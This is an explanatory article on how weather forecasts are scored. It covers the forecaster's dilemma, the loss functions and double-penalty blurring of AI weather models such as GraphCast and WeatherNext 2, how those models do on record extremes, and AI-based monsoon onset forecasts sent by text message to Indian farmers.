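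*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how a forecaster's incentives change if the public checks forecasts only after a disaster. The Brier penalty is then always (1 − q)², so the best forecast is 100 per cent whatever the forecaster believes. In the formula for wet bias, ignoring the calm days makes the weight on the others in effect infinite. After most disasters, a forecaster who always predicts calamity will look wiser than an honest one.

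They tested this with simulated outcomes, which could represent flood levels, with an average of 0 and a typical deviation of 1. A third of the variation was predictable and the rest was chance. The honest forecaster knew the predictable part, a second forecaster always predicted the average, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to the honest forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes only |
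|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all cases the extremist's error was nearly four times the honest forecaster's, but on the highest outcomes the extremist scored best. Those outcomes were high partly by chance, so even the best possible forecast was usually too low. The extremist's advantage depends on how much chance affects the outcomes. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes more predictable, the honest forecaster scored best on the extremes too.

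Businesses can make the same mistake. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its sales forecast was good. If the shop checks its forecasts only on such days, it will conclude that they are too low, even if they are perfectly calibrated.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of by the outcome. An inspector can fairly take all the days on which a forecaster gave a 20 per cent chance of a flood and count the floods. Someone who always predicts disaster quickly fails that test. The inspector can also emphasise extremes with a score that stays proper, such as the Brier score for forecasts that a river will rise above various dangerous levels, averaged over all days, including those when the river stayed low.

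On a score of this kind, the extremist in the simulation had a penalty of 0.575, the honest forecaster 0.018, and the forecaster who always gave the average 0.019. Such a score makes exaggeration easy to detect, but a service would need a long record of rare events to tell a skilful forecaster from one who only knows the averages. In several further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that ordinary scores over all outcomes identified the better forecast at least as reliably as scores that concentrated on the extremes.

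## AI weather models trained to minimise average error

A well-chosen warning threshold is of little use if the forecasts it relies on are poor, and more and more of those forecasts come from machine-learning models. Traditional models solve physical equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Learned models are instead trained to imitate the weather of past decades, so they become good at whatever their loss function measures.

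### How GraphCast learned

Google DeepMind released GraphCast, the best-known early model, in 2022. It was one of the first learned models to match or beat the leading physics-based forecast, produced by ECMWF, up to 10 days ahead. Its grid covers the globe with about a million points, a quarter of a degree apart. GraphCast takes the weather now and six hours ago and predicts 227 quantities at each point six hours ahead, such as temperature, wind and humidity at 37 heights. It forecasts further ahead by treating its own prediction as the current weather and repeating the step.

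As *GraphCast* (2022) explains, the engineers trained it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They ran forecasts up to three days forward from past dates and adjusted the model to reduce

loss = the average, over dates, steps and grid points i, of the sum over quantities j of s_j × w_j × a_i × (forecast − actual)².

Here s_j puts temperature, wind and the other variables on a common scale, based on how much each normally changes in six hours. The engineers chose the weight w_j, which at altitude is proportional to air pressure, so the dense air near the ground counts more than the thin air above. At the surface, temperature has a weight of 1.0, while rain, sea-level pressure and the two components of wind have 0.1 each. All the weights add up to 7.4, so surface temperature makes up about 14 per cent of the total and rain a little over 1 per cent. The engineers tuned the surface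 weights to get roughly similar accuracy across variables, a criterion unrelated to how much harm a wrong forecast does.

The last weight, a_i, is the area of the grid cell, so every square kilometre counts the same. Ocean covers about 71 per cent of the planet and gets the same share of the weight. Greater London has about 0.1 per cent of the world's people but only 0.0003 per cent of its surface. If the loss weighted cells by population instead of area, London's weight would be about 350 times as large.

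Weather travels, so an error over the Atlantic today can become an error over Europe in a few days. That is a good reason to count errors over the ocean, but it does not show that a square kilometre of empty sea should count as much as a square kilometre of city.

### The double penalty

Squared error also penalises a misplaced storm twice, which forecasters call the double penalty. Suppose a storm 100 km across raises the wind by 20 metres per second, and a model forecasts it with the right shape and strength but 100 km too far east. The forecast is wrong by 20 where the storm hits and by 20 where it was predicted to hit, so the squared errors add up to 400 + 400 = 800. A forecast of no storm is wrong only where the storm hits and scores 400. The misplaced forecast therefore scores twice as badly, even though it would have put the region on alert.

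The model can do better still by hedging. In the table, the storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, which are 100 km apart.

| Forecast | Squared error if it hits A | Squared error if it hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm at A | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| No storm | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Half-strength storm at both | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A model trained to minimise average squared error can score best by forecasting weather that will certainly not happen. If a storm is equally likely to hit any one of ten towns and would add 20 metres per second to the wind there, the best-scoring forecast adds 2 metres per second in all ten, and the storm almost disappears from the map.

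Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the general rule. Measure the weather so that its natural variation has a standard deviation of 1, and let the forecasts have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with what happens. The expected squared error is

1 + σ² − 2σρ = (1 − ρ²) + (σ − ρ)²,

which is lowest when σ equals ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, the best-scoring forecast shows only half of the natural variation. Small features are the hardest to predict, so they fade first. In GraphCast's five-day forecasts, patterns with wavelengths of about 1,250 km had lost a quarter of their natural energy, and finer ones had lost more. A hurricane is much smaller than that. GraphCast's developers recognised the blurring and called for models that express uncertainty more explicitly.

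### Two ways to keep the storm

Subich and colleagues, who work for Canada's environment ministry, repaired the loss function. They split each weather map into waves of different lengths. For one wavelength, let f be the strength of the waves in the forecast, r their strength in reality, and c their coherence, which is 1 when the two sets of waves line up perfectly. The squared error for that wavelength is

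(f − r)² + 2fr(1 − c).

The first part measures errors in strength and the second errors in position. The trouble is that a model can shrink the second part without improving any positions, simply by making f smaller. Subich and colleagues therefore replaced fr with the larger of f² and r²:

(f − r)² + 2 max(f², r²)(1 − c).

When r = 1 and c = 0.5, a half-strength forecast scores 0.75 under squared error and a full-strength forecast scores 1. Under the new loss, the half-strength forecast scores 1.25 and the full-strength one still scores 1, so weakening the forecast no longer improves its score.

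Retraining GraphCast this way took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor. The finest scale at which its forecasts had realistic variation improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The original GraphCast made tropical cyclones too weak, and the error grew at longer range. The retrained version matched their observed strength about as well as ECMWF's analysis did, and its storm positions were no worse. At long range it produced more small-scale variation than real weather has. It still gives a single forecast, which cannot show that the storm might hit either town.

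The other remedy is to produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same day, and to score the whole set. The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability that the wind will be z or less, and y is the wind that actually blows, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz,

where 1(z ≥ y) is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for "the wind will be at most z", added up over every possible z, and like the Brier score it is strictly proper. For an ensemble of M forecasts x₁ to x_M, it works out as

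CRPS = (1/M) Σ |x_j − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |x_j − x_k|.

The first term is the average error of the forecasts. The second rewards differences among them. Without it, the model would score best by producing the same forecast M times.

In the example of the two towns, suppose one forecast puts the full storm at A and the other puts it at B. In each town the forecasts are 20 and 0, so the average miss is 10, the credit is 5 and the score is 5. The total is 10 wherever the storm goes. Two copies of the half-strength forecast total 20, as do two copies of "no storm", so the realistic pair now has the best score.

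Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe in *AIFS-CRPS* how ECMWF used this score to train an ensemble version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Training on large ensembles takes a lot of computing power, so they used only two or four forecasts at a time, and the formula above is biased for such small sets. A "fair" version corrects this by dividing the double sum by 2M(M − 1). But with two forecasts, if one is exactly right, the fair score is zero however far off the other is. They therefore mixed 95 per cent of the fair score with 5 per cent of the ordinary one. Their model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times in the medium range, and its forecasts showed no visible blurring after 10 days.

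GenCast, Google DeepMind's first ensemble model, uses a different method called diffusion. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a plausible weather map remains, and different noise gives a different map. Its training also uses squared error, but only to learn how to remove noise, so each forecast is one possible outcome and not an average of them all. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report in *GenCast* that the model beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 targets.

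Its successor, FGN, which Google also calls WeatherNext 2, went back to the CRPS. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, found that it outperformed GenCast and ran eight times faster. Its loss scores each place separately, so it doesn't require a forecast storm to be coherent across the map. FGN's storms are coherent because the model applies the same 32 random numbers everywhere on the globe, which makes neighbouring places vary together. FGN took its loss weights for area, height and variable from GraphCast and GenCast, with one change to reduce overfitting. Better scoring of uncertainty therefore did not resolve whose weather should count.

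### Records and unseen storms

Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5 per cent of grid points in global simulations, so a model can have an excellent average score and still fail on them. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the FourCastNet model on data without any Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, then used them to forecast 20 Category 5 storms. These versions were about as accurate on the world's weather overall as versions trained on all the data. But the storms they forecast stopped strengthening at roughly Category 3, and when a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, they predicted that it would weaken.

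Versions trained without the strong storms of only one ocean basin forecast strong storms there much better, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. That is reassuring for places where a record storm would be ordinary somewhere else, but less reassuring about storms stronger than any on Earth so far.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on real weather records from 2020. They counted 162,751 heat records, in which a grid point was hotter than in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017, along with 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and a Chinese model, FuXi, generally had smaller errors than ECMWF's main physics-based model. On the records, the physics-based model beat them and a third AI model,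 Pangu-Weather, at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. The team's proposed remedies include adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining AI with physics, according to KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works.

All three AI models gave single forecasts and were trained on average error, so their forecasts were bound to look too mild on days chosen because something extreme had happened. This is the forecaster's dilemma again. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid it by also choosing cases in which the forecast itself broke a record, and the physics-based model still did better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published six months later, gives a fuller picture by counting both missed records and false alarms in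 forecasts for 2022, one to ten days ahead. The table converts its rates for the physics-based model and for Aurora, the AI model with the fewest false alarms, into errors per 100 records that occurred.

| Record | Physics: missed | Physics: false alarms | Aurora: missed | Aurora: false alarms | Physics is better if one miss is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47 | 99 | 73 | 11 | 3.3 false alarms |
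| Cold | 49 | 43 | 65 | 10 | 2.1 false alarms |
| Wind | 62 | 62 | 90 | 6 | 2.0 false alarms |

The last column is calculated from the others. On heat, the physics-based model misses 26 fewer records but raises 88 more false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A city that opens cooling centres would probably accept that trade, but a factory that shuts down at great expense might not.

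The scores that researchers use also give relative weights to false alarms and misses, though nobody chose those weights with a city or a factory in mind. Zhang and colleagues mainly measured errors only on days when a record fell, which leaves false alarms unpenalised. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that covers all days but concentrates on values beyond the old record. It can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. The physics-based model generally does better on the first score, and the AI models do better on the second at longer lead times.

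### How far the 2026 models have closed the gap

Comparing ensembles is fairer, because each user can apply a threshold to the probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Three days ahead, GenCast's Brier score for record heat was 21 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's was 24 per cent better. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. When London broke its record in July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures close to it.

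These results depend on which reconstruction of the weather counts as the truth. ERA5 shows 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis shows 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the operational analysis, which was also used in the final training of both AI models. Against ERA5, the AI models' advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. They were ahead again, by 7 to 19 per cent on records, when tested against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither model had trained directly. The station measurements are the best evidence of the three, and they suggest a smaller but real lead.

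In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles with a version of the CRPS that counts only the range beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18 to 34 per cent on heat and 34 to 41 per cent on cold. At ten days, their lead had narrowed to 2 to 10 per cent on heat and 9 to 17 per cent on cold. Wind was harder for the AI models. At two days, three were 16 to 19 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble, but a small version of GenCast was 29 per cent worse. At ten days, for winds far beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2 was about 5 per cent worse than the physics-based ensemble.

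Almost all of WeatherNext 2's improvement in two-day forecasts of heat records in this test came from days when no record fell, because it gave lower probabilities to records that never happened. This benefits anyone harmed by false alarms, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will predict the next deadly heatwave.

AI models also forecast a cyclone's position better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that WeatherNext 2 predicted position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. But the peak winds predicted by WeatherNext 2 and GenCast were too weak, while those of the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. An emergency manager should therefore prefer the AI forecast when deciding which coast to evacuate, but has reason to check the physics-based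 forecast when judging whether a sea wall or a roof will hold.

Weather services already use these models. ECMWF was running AIFS four times a day by the end of 2024 and brought its AI ensemble into operation in 2025, alongside its physics-based forecasts. Google runs GenCast and WeatherNext 2 on current data. Other forecasting centres have begun to blend AI models with their existing ones, according to Wessel and colleagues. Most AI models still get the current state of the atmosphere, from which they start their forecasts, from a physics-based system that combines observations from around the world.

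### Repairing a general model for each user

Defenders of a general objective reply that each user can adjust the forecasts afterwards, and Biegert and colleagues give this some support. After statistical correction, the physics-based and AI models were about equally informative about coming records. Most of the difference in their scores came from poor calibration, which a user with past data can often fix.

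Even a blurred forecast can be useful after correction. In the example of ten towns, past records would show that a forecast of an extra 2 metres per second means a 10 per cent chance of a full storm. A householder whose cost-loss threshold is 5 per cent can then act on that probability. But correcting each town's forecast separately cannot show that only one town will be hit, which a rescue service covering all ten needs to know.

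Wessel and colleagues tested a standard correction on the physics-based ensemble. It replaces the set of forecasts with a bell curve, and a formula fitted to earlier years sets the curve's centre and width from the ensemble's mean and spread. The correction cut the share of records hotter than every forecast to 9 to 16 per cent, as low as for the AI models. But the corrected forecasts predicted records too often, and records happened only 72 per cent as often as forecast. The correction improved the ensemble's Brier score for record heat by 14 per cent, a much smaller gain than the AI models made. Weather services use more elaborate corrections, and could apply them to AI forecasts too.

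Adjusting a model's output after training works well only when training has taught the model the relevant distinctions, as with the X-ray models that Autor and colleagues trained. If the loss gives rain little more than 1 per cent of the weight, the model may never learn some of the patterns needed to forecast rain. Some users also need a quantity that no average over grid points measures, such as the date the monsoon begins. Corrections also require good local data. ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, so a service that corrects its forecasts against ERA5 will reproduce the mistake.

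### Counting people instead of area

A loss that weights errors by their effect on people would be easy to write down. A designer could replace the area weight a_i in GraphCast's loss with the number of people in the cell, or with the damage an error there is likely to cause. Neither GraphCast's loss nor FGN's contains such a term. The tests of records come slightly closer to this because they count only land, but they still give a square kilometre of the Sahara the same weight as one in Cairo.

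Each alternative has its own bias. Weighting errors only by population would give almost no weight to the oceans where many storms form, so a designer would probably have to weight by both population and area. Weighting them by damage in dollars would favour rich cities, where buildings cost more.

The existing loss may already favour some countries. GraphCast uses one scale for temperature errors across the whole planet, so an error of 2 degrees counts the same everywhere. An error of that size is a serious failure in much of the tropics, where the temperature hardly changes from day to day, but a good forecast in Siberia. Most of the total error probably comes from places with changeable weather, so training probably concentrates on reducing errors there. That may disadvantage the tropics, where many of the world's poorest countries are.

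Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's forecasts of extreme heat by 31 to 32 per cent over Asia, with its smallest gains over Africa and the southern hemisphere outside the tropics. The standard correction improved forecasts over Africa by only 2 to 3 per cent. These figures cover a single year and measure improvement, not accuracy, so they do not show which region has the worst forecasts. A service that wanted to treat countries equally would need to know the error for each region, compared with what is normal there, and decide how much accuracy it would give up elsewhere to help the region with the worst forecasts.

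## Monsoon forecasts chosen for what Indian farmers need

About 55 per cent of India's sown area has irrigation, according to Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level*. Farmers on the rest depend on rain, most of which falls in a single season of about four months, and they must choose when and what to sow before they know when lasting rain will begin. If they sow during a false start, a wet spell followed by weeks of dry weather, the seeds sprout and the seedlings then die. Waiting until the rains are certain avoids this but loses part of the growing season.

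Suppose that sowing at the first heavy rain earns a farmer an extra 4,000 rupees if the rain lasts and costs him 6,000 rupees to sow again if it does not. If q is the chance of a false start, he should sow when q × 6,000 is less than (1 − q) × 4,000, that is, when q is below 40 per cent. His neighbour has no money for a second sowing and would lose a crop worth 40,000 rupees, so her limit is about 9 per cent. If q is 30 per cent, he should sow and she should wait. As in the cost-loss model, one yes-or-no forecast cannot suit them both.

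### Why average error misses the date

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that AI weather models learn by reducing their average error over the whole globe a few hours or days ahead. That training does not specifically reward a model for predicting the change from the dry season to the wet one. The invented month in the table shows how far the two aims can diverge.

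| | Rain per day, days 1–5 | Days 6–20 | Days 21–30 | Average squared error | Start of lasting rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | 15 mm | 0 mm | 10 mm | – | Day 21 |
| Forecast P | 15 mm | 4 mm | 10 mm | 8 | Day 1 |
| Forecast Q | 20 mm | 0 mm | 15 mm | 12.5 | Day 21 |

Forecast P has the lower error, but it predicts drizzle during the dry spell, so a farmer who trusts it sows on day 1 and loses the seedlings. Forecast Q exaggerates the rain on every wet day but gets the date right. Squared error favors forecasts like P for the same reason that it blurs storms.

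A single monsoon date for the whole country is not much use to farmers either. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) has long forecast when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date has little correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere, according to Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*.

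Both teams started from a definition of monsoon onset for farming that Vincent Moron and Andrew Robertson published in 2014. Onset is the first day of the first five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place, as long as no ten-day period in the next 30 days has less than 5 mm of rain. The first condition is meant to ensure enough rain for seeds to sprout, and the second rules out false starts.

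The second condition is very hard to forecast, because predicting an onset 15 days ahead requires rain forecasts for 45 days. For their benchmark, Masiwal and colleagues therefore replaced it with a date cutoff. They defined the onset as the first sufficient wet spell after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala. This removes about 74 per cent of false starts, but it still counts the rest as real and misses any genuine onset in May.

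In *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on false starts. The models predicted them well up to 10 days ahead and less well after that. When the models gave a false start a high probability, it happened less often than forecast.

### Six AI models and a physics-based one

Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model on past seasons. They used forecasts made on two days a week from early May until the rains came. Many earlier tests began just before a known onset, which leaves little time for false alarms. The team checked the forecasts against rain gauges in ten squares, each about 400 km wide, in India's core monsoon zone.

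The table gives Masiwal and colleagues' results for 2019 to 2024. It omits one AI model, FuXi-S2S, for which they had only three of those years. The error is the average number of days between predicted and actual onset, counting only forecasts that predicted an onset in the period. A prediction off by more than three days, or five in the longer period, counts as a false alarm.

| Forecast | Error, 1–15 days ahead | False alarms | Missed onsets | Error, 16–30 days ahead | False alarms | Missed onsets |
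|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average date | 5.7 | 17% | 42% | 6.9 | 30% | 23% |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 3.8 | 17% | 19% | 6.7 | 31% | 16% |
| AIFS | 3.9 | 20% | 18% | 7.4 | 37% | 17% |
| NeuralGCM | 3.4 | 16% | 25% | 7.1 | 38% | 14% |
| GenCast | 3.1 | 11% | 30% | 6.2 | 31% | 23% |
| FuXi | 3.1 | 7% | 41% | 7.6 | 34% | 29% |
| GraphCast | 4.5 | 24% | 15% | 8.9 | 48% | 10% |

Every model predicted the onset date more accurately than the historical average up to 15 days ahead, but most were no better beyond that. Even the average error in the onset date can mislead. FuXi tied for the smallest error up to 15 days ahead, but it missed 41 per cent of onsets, about as many as the historical average did. GraphCast missed the fewest onsets but raised the most false alarms. A farmer who cannot afford a second sowing has most to fear from false alarms, while one with seed to spare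 might prefer GraphCast.

Six seasons are too few to rank the models with confidence, and AIFS had trained on some of them. The team therefore also tested the models on 1965 to 1978, before the AI models' training data begin, and most still beat the historical average up to 15 days ahead.

The team chose AIFS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations for large-scale air movement with a neural network for smaller processes. GenCast had smaller errors than either in both periods, so the table doesn't quite support the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, which describes the two chosen models as the best at predicting the monsoon. The team excluded GenCast because running it on decades of past seasons took about 100 times as much computing as the other models, and rejected FuXi because in some years it predicted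 no onset at all.

### What a farmer already knows

A forecast helps only if it improves on what the farmer would otherwise believe. Weather services often compare onset forecasts with fixed historical odds, and Aitken and colleagues show that this test is too easy. In one area of south-central India, the historical odds of onset in the week after 26 June are 9 per cent. But a farmer who has seen no lasting rain by 26 June knows the onset is still to come, and given that, the chance is 42 per cent. A forecast of 25 per cent might look like an improvement on 9 per cent but would mislead a farmer who believed it.

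Aitken and colleagues call these updated odds "evolving expectations" and require a forecast to beat them before anyone sends it out. The AI models alone did not do so more than a week ahead. The team therefore used a regression to combine the updated odds with the rain forecasts from AIFS and NeuralGCM. It gives the probability that onset will come in each of the next four weeks, or later. The regression gives a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when wet spells usually last, so historical patterns make up for the models' inability to predict a dry spell six weeks away.

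In tests on 2000 to 2024, the blend's Brier score for the coming week was about 15 per cent better than the updated odds' score and 25 per cent better than the fixed odds' score. The advantage shrank with each further week but lasted to the fourth, or only to the third in the older test seasons.

### Text messages to 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts from the blend by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The non-profit Precision Development (2025) led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers. The project's web page, *Forecast Issued* (2025), shows all five probabilities for each square of about 200 km. The texts, in five languages, reduced these to the most likely two-week period, or a single week if its chance was above 65 per cent. Experts reviewed the forecasts twice a week.

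Simplifying the forecast is a compromise. Aitken and colleagues prove that farmers with different circumstances do at least as well with calibrated probabilities as with a simplified forecast, provided they understand the probabilities. Suppose the chances of the monsoon arriving in each of the next four weeks are 10, 25, 30 and 20 per cent, with a 15 per cent chance that it arrives later. A simplified forecast might give only the most likely fortnight, weeks two and three, at 55 per cent. That is easy to understand, but a farmer deciding whether to switch to a faster-growing crop may care most about the 15 per cent chance of a later arrival.

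The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. Both AI models had predicted the dry period in forecasts starting from 20 May. Over the season, the blend's Brier score was about 20 per cent better than that of the fixed historical odds. Much of this margin arose because the historical odds did badly in an unusual year, while the blend was about as accurate as in a normal one.

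The models did less well alone. Masiwal and colleagues reran NeuralGCM for 2025 with the data available at the time, instead of the cleaned-up data that arrive days later. Its average error up to 15 days ahead rose from 2.5 to 3.2 days, and the share of onsets it missed rose from 17 to 27 per cent. Over the full 30 days, its Brier score was slightly worse than that of the historical odds. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* says the blend accurately predicted the onset up to a month ahead. That is generous, because the blend gained little at that range in earlier seasons.

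The forecasts came too late in seven of the 28 squares that received them, where lasting rain, by the farming definition, had begun before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues leave these forecasts out of the scores because they do not reflect the model's skill, though they were as useless to the farmers there as wrong ones.

### A trial in 250 villages

An earlier experiment had shown that farmers act on forecasts of when the monsoon will begin. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly divided 250 villages in the southern state of Telangana into three groups. One received a forecast of the onset date, another received index insurance, which pays out when a measurement such as rainfall crosses a set level, and the third received neither. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research about 40 days ahead, in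 time for farmers to change how much land they planted and which crops they grew. According to the research network J-PAL, the forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years, and when researchers applied the method to old data, it was right in about 73 per cent of the past fifty years.

Global Issues' *India's Farmers Could Use Better Monsoon Forecasts* (2024) reports that farmers' own guesses about when the rains would arrive had varied widely. The forecast was bad news for those who had expected the rains sooner, and they substantially reduced the land they planted and some of their spending on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. It was good news for those who had expected the rains later. They planted more and spent more on inputs, and some made higher farm profits.

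Profits are an incomplete measure of whether farmers were better off. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a farmer who earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which happens one year in ten. Insurance would change these incomes to 81 and 16, but it isn't worth buying without a forecast. Suppose a forecast identifies the 20 per cent of years in which the chance of drought is 50 per cent. If he insures only in those years, his average income falls slightly, from 90 to 89.7, but his worst income rises from nothing to 16 because he is insured in every drought. He gains by a standard measure of wellbeing, in which each extra rupee matters less to a richer person. A single-season trial also captures only one outcome, so if the rains came on time that year, every precaution would look like a waste.

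Aitken and colleagues therefore propose counting how many farmers change a decision. Under their assumptions, which include calibrated forecasts, any farmer who changes a decision expects to gain by it. India's Press Information Bureau reports that 31 to 52 per cent of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing or land preparation because of the 2025 forecasts. The count is useful only if the forecasts are also checked against the rain, because an alarming and false forecast would change even more decisions.

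### The weather department's own system in 2026

In May 2026 IMD launched its own forecast of local onset, which combines AI with existing models. Every Wednesday it gives probabilities for up to four weeks ahead in 3,196 blocks, or sub-districts (Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India*, 2026). It keeps the farmers' definition of onset as a five-day rainy spell with no long dry spell in the following 30 days. The earth sciences minister said its error was four days but did not say how far ahead those forecasts were made. In the earlier benchmark, errors roughly doubled from the first fortnight of the forecast to the second. Telangana planned to send the forecasts as texts, voice notes and images so that they would also reach people who cannot read (Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for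 farmers*).

In a separate forecast, IMD had expected the 2026 monsoon to reach Kerala by 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). It arrived on 4 June, stalled from 8 to 15 June, and picked up again only after 18 June (The Indian Express, *June 2026 set to be fifth driest-ever since 1901*, 2026). By 28 June the country had received 43 per cent less rain than normal for the month, and sowing had barely begun (Financial Express, *IMD sees driest June in 16 years with 43% rain deficiency*, 2026). A local onset forecast should catch a delay like this, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparison of the new block forecasts with the dates on which the rains came.

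### Whose decision, and whose loss

Researchers and officials chose the measure, with some influence from farmers. In focus groups, farmers generally did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, so the 2025 forecasts counted only rain after IMD had declared the monsoon's arrival in Kerala. Because the forecasts give probabilities, farmers can act on them according to how much risk they can take. The forecasts do not help a farmer whose decision depends on some other event, such as a dry week for harvesting or enough standing water to transplant rice, and a farmer with a well may not need the onset date at all.

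The programme also left out some of the farmers most exposed to false starts of the monsoon. Masiwal and colleagues explain that it avoided areas where dry spells had often followed the first rains, and areas where the onset date varies greatly within one square. Forecasts there would have been less reliable. Leaving these areas out protected farmers from bad advice, but it also left them with only their own judgement about when to sow.

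Aitken and colleagues assume that one farmer's choice does not affect another's income. That is reasonable for a trial in 250 villages but less so for messages to 38 million people. If a forecast of late rain leads farmers across a whole state to plant the same hardy crop, seed may run short and the crop's price may fall at harvest.

When a forecast is wrong, the farmer pays for a second sowing or goes without a crop. If a perfectly calibrated forecast gives an event a 70 per cent chance, the event still fails to happen three times in ten. Everyone in the forecast square is affected at once, so neighbours may have little to lend each other. Insurance could spread that loss. The Telangana trial gave forecasts and insurance to separate villages, so it cannot show whether farmers would use a forecast better if they were insured against its errors.
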